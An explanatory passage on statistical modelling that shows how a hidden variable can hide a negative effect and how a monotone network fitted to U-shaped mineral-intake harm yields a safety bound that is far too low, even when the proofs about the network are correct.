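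A hidden variable can also conceal a real negative effect. Suppose operators always add half as much alkali as there is acid in a tank. The acid left after neutralisation equals the amount of alkali added. If the records omit the original acid, they show more remaining acid whenever more alkali was added, and a monotone network would fit them perfectly. But if a new controller adds less alkali to the same acid, the remaining acid rises while the model predicts a fall. Detecting this error requires varying the alkali while holding the original acid constant.

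### Monotone fits to U-shaped harm

A monotone network can't represent a U-shaped harm, such as that of the mineral whose best daily intake is 10 mg. Suppose the data cover 100 people at each daily intake of 10, 15 and 20 mg, and one person who takes none.

| Daily intake | People | True harm | Best monotone fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 mg | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10 mg | 100 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 15 mg | 100 | 5 | 5 |
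| 20 mg | 100 | 10 | 10 |

The fit has an R² of 0.98. With straight lines between the data points, it gives a worst-case harm of about 2 under a cap of 12 mg, but the true worst case is 10, for a person who takes none. Any monotone network trained to minimise squared error will approach the same fit at these points. Proofs that the network is monotone and that its output never exceeds 2.1 under the cap would both be correct, but the safety bound would still be too low by a factor of about five.

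One measurement lies far above its prediction, a warning sign that is easy to miss in an average over 301 people. The analyst should check the largest underestimate as well as the average error, particularly where data are sparse. If she requires the monotone model to lie at or above every measurement, the measurement from the person with no intake raises the model to at least 10 everywhere, which gives the correct bound here. But if nobody in the data takes less than 10 mg, neither check reveals the problem, and she can correct the bound only with outside knowledge about deficiency.
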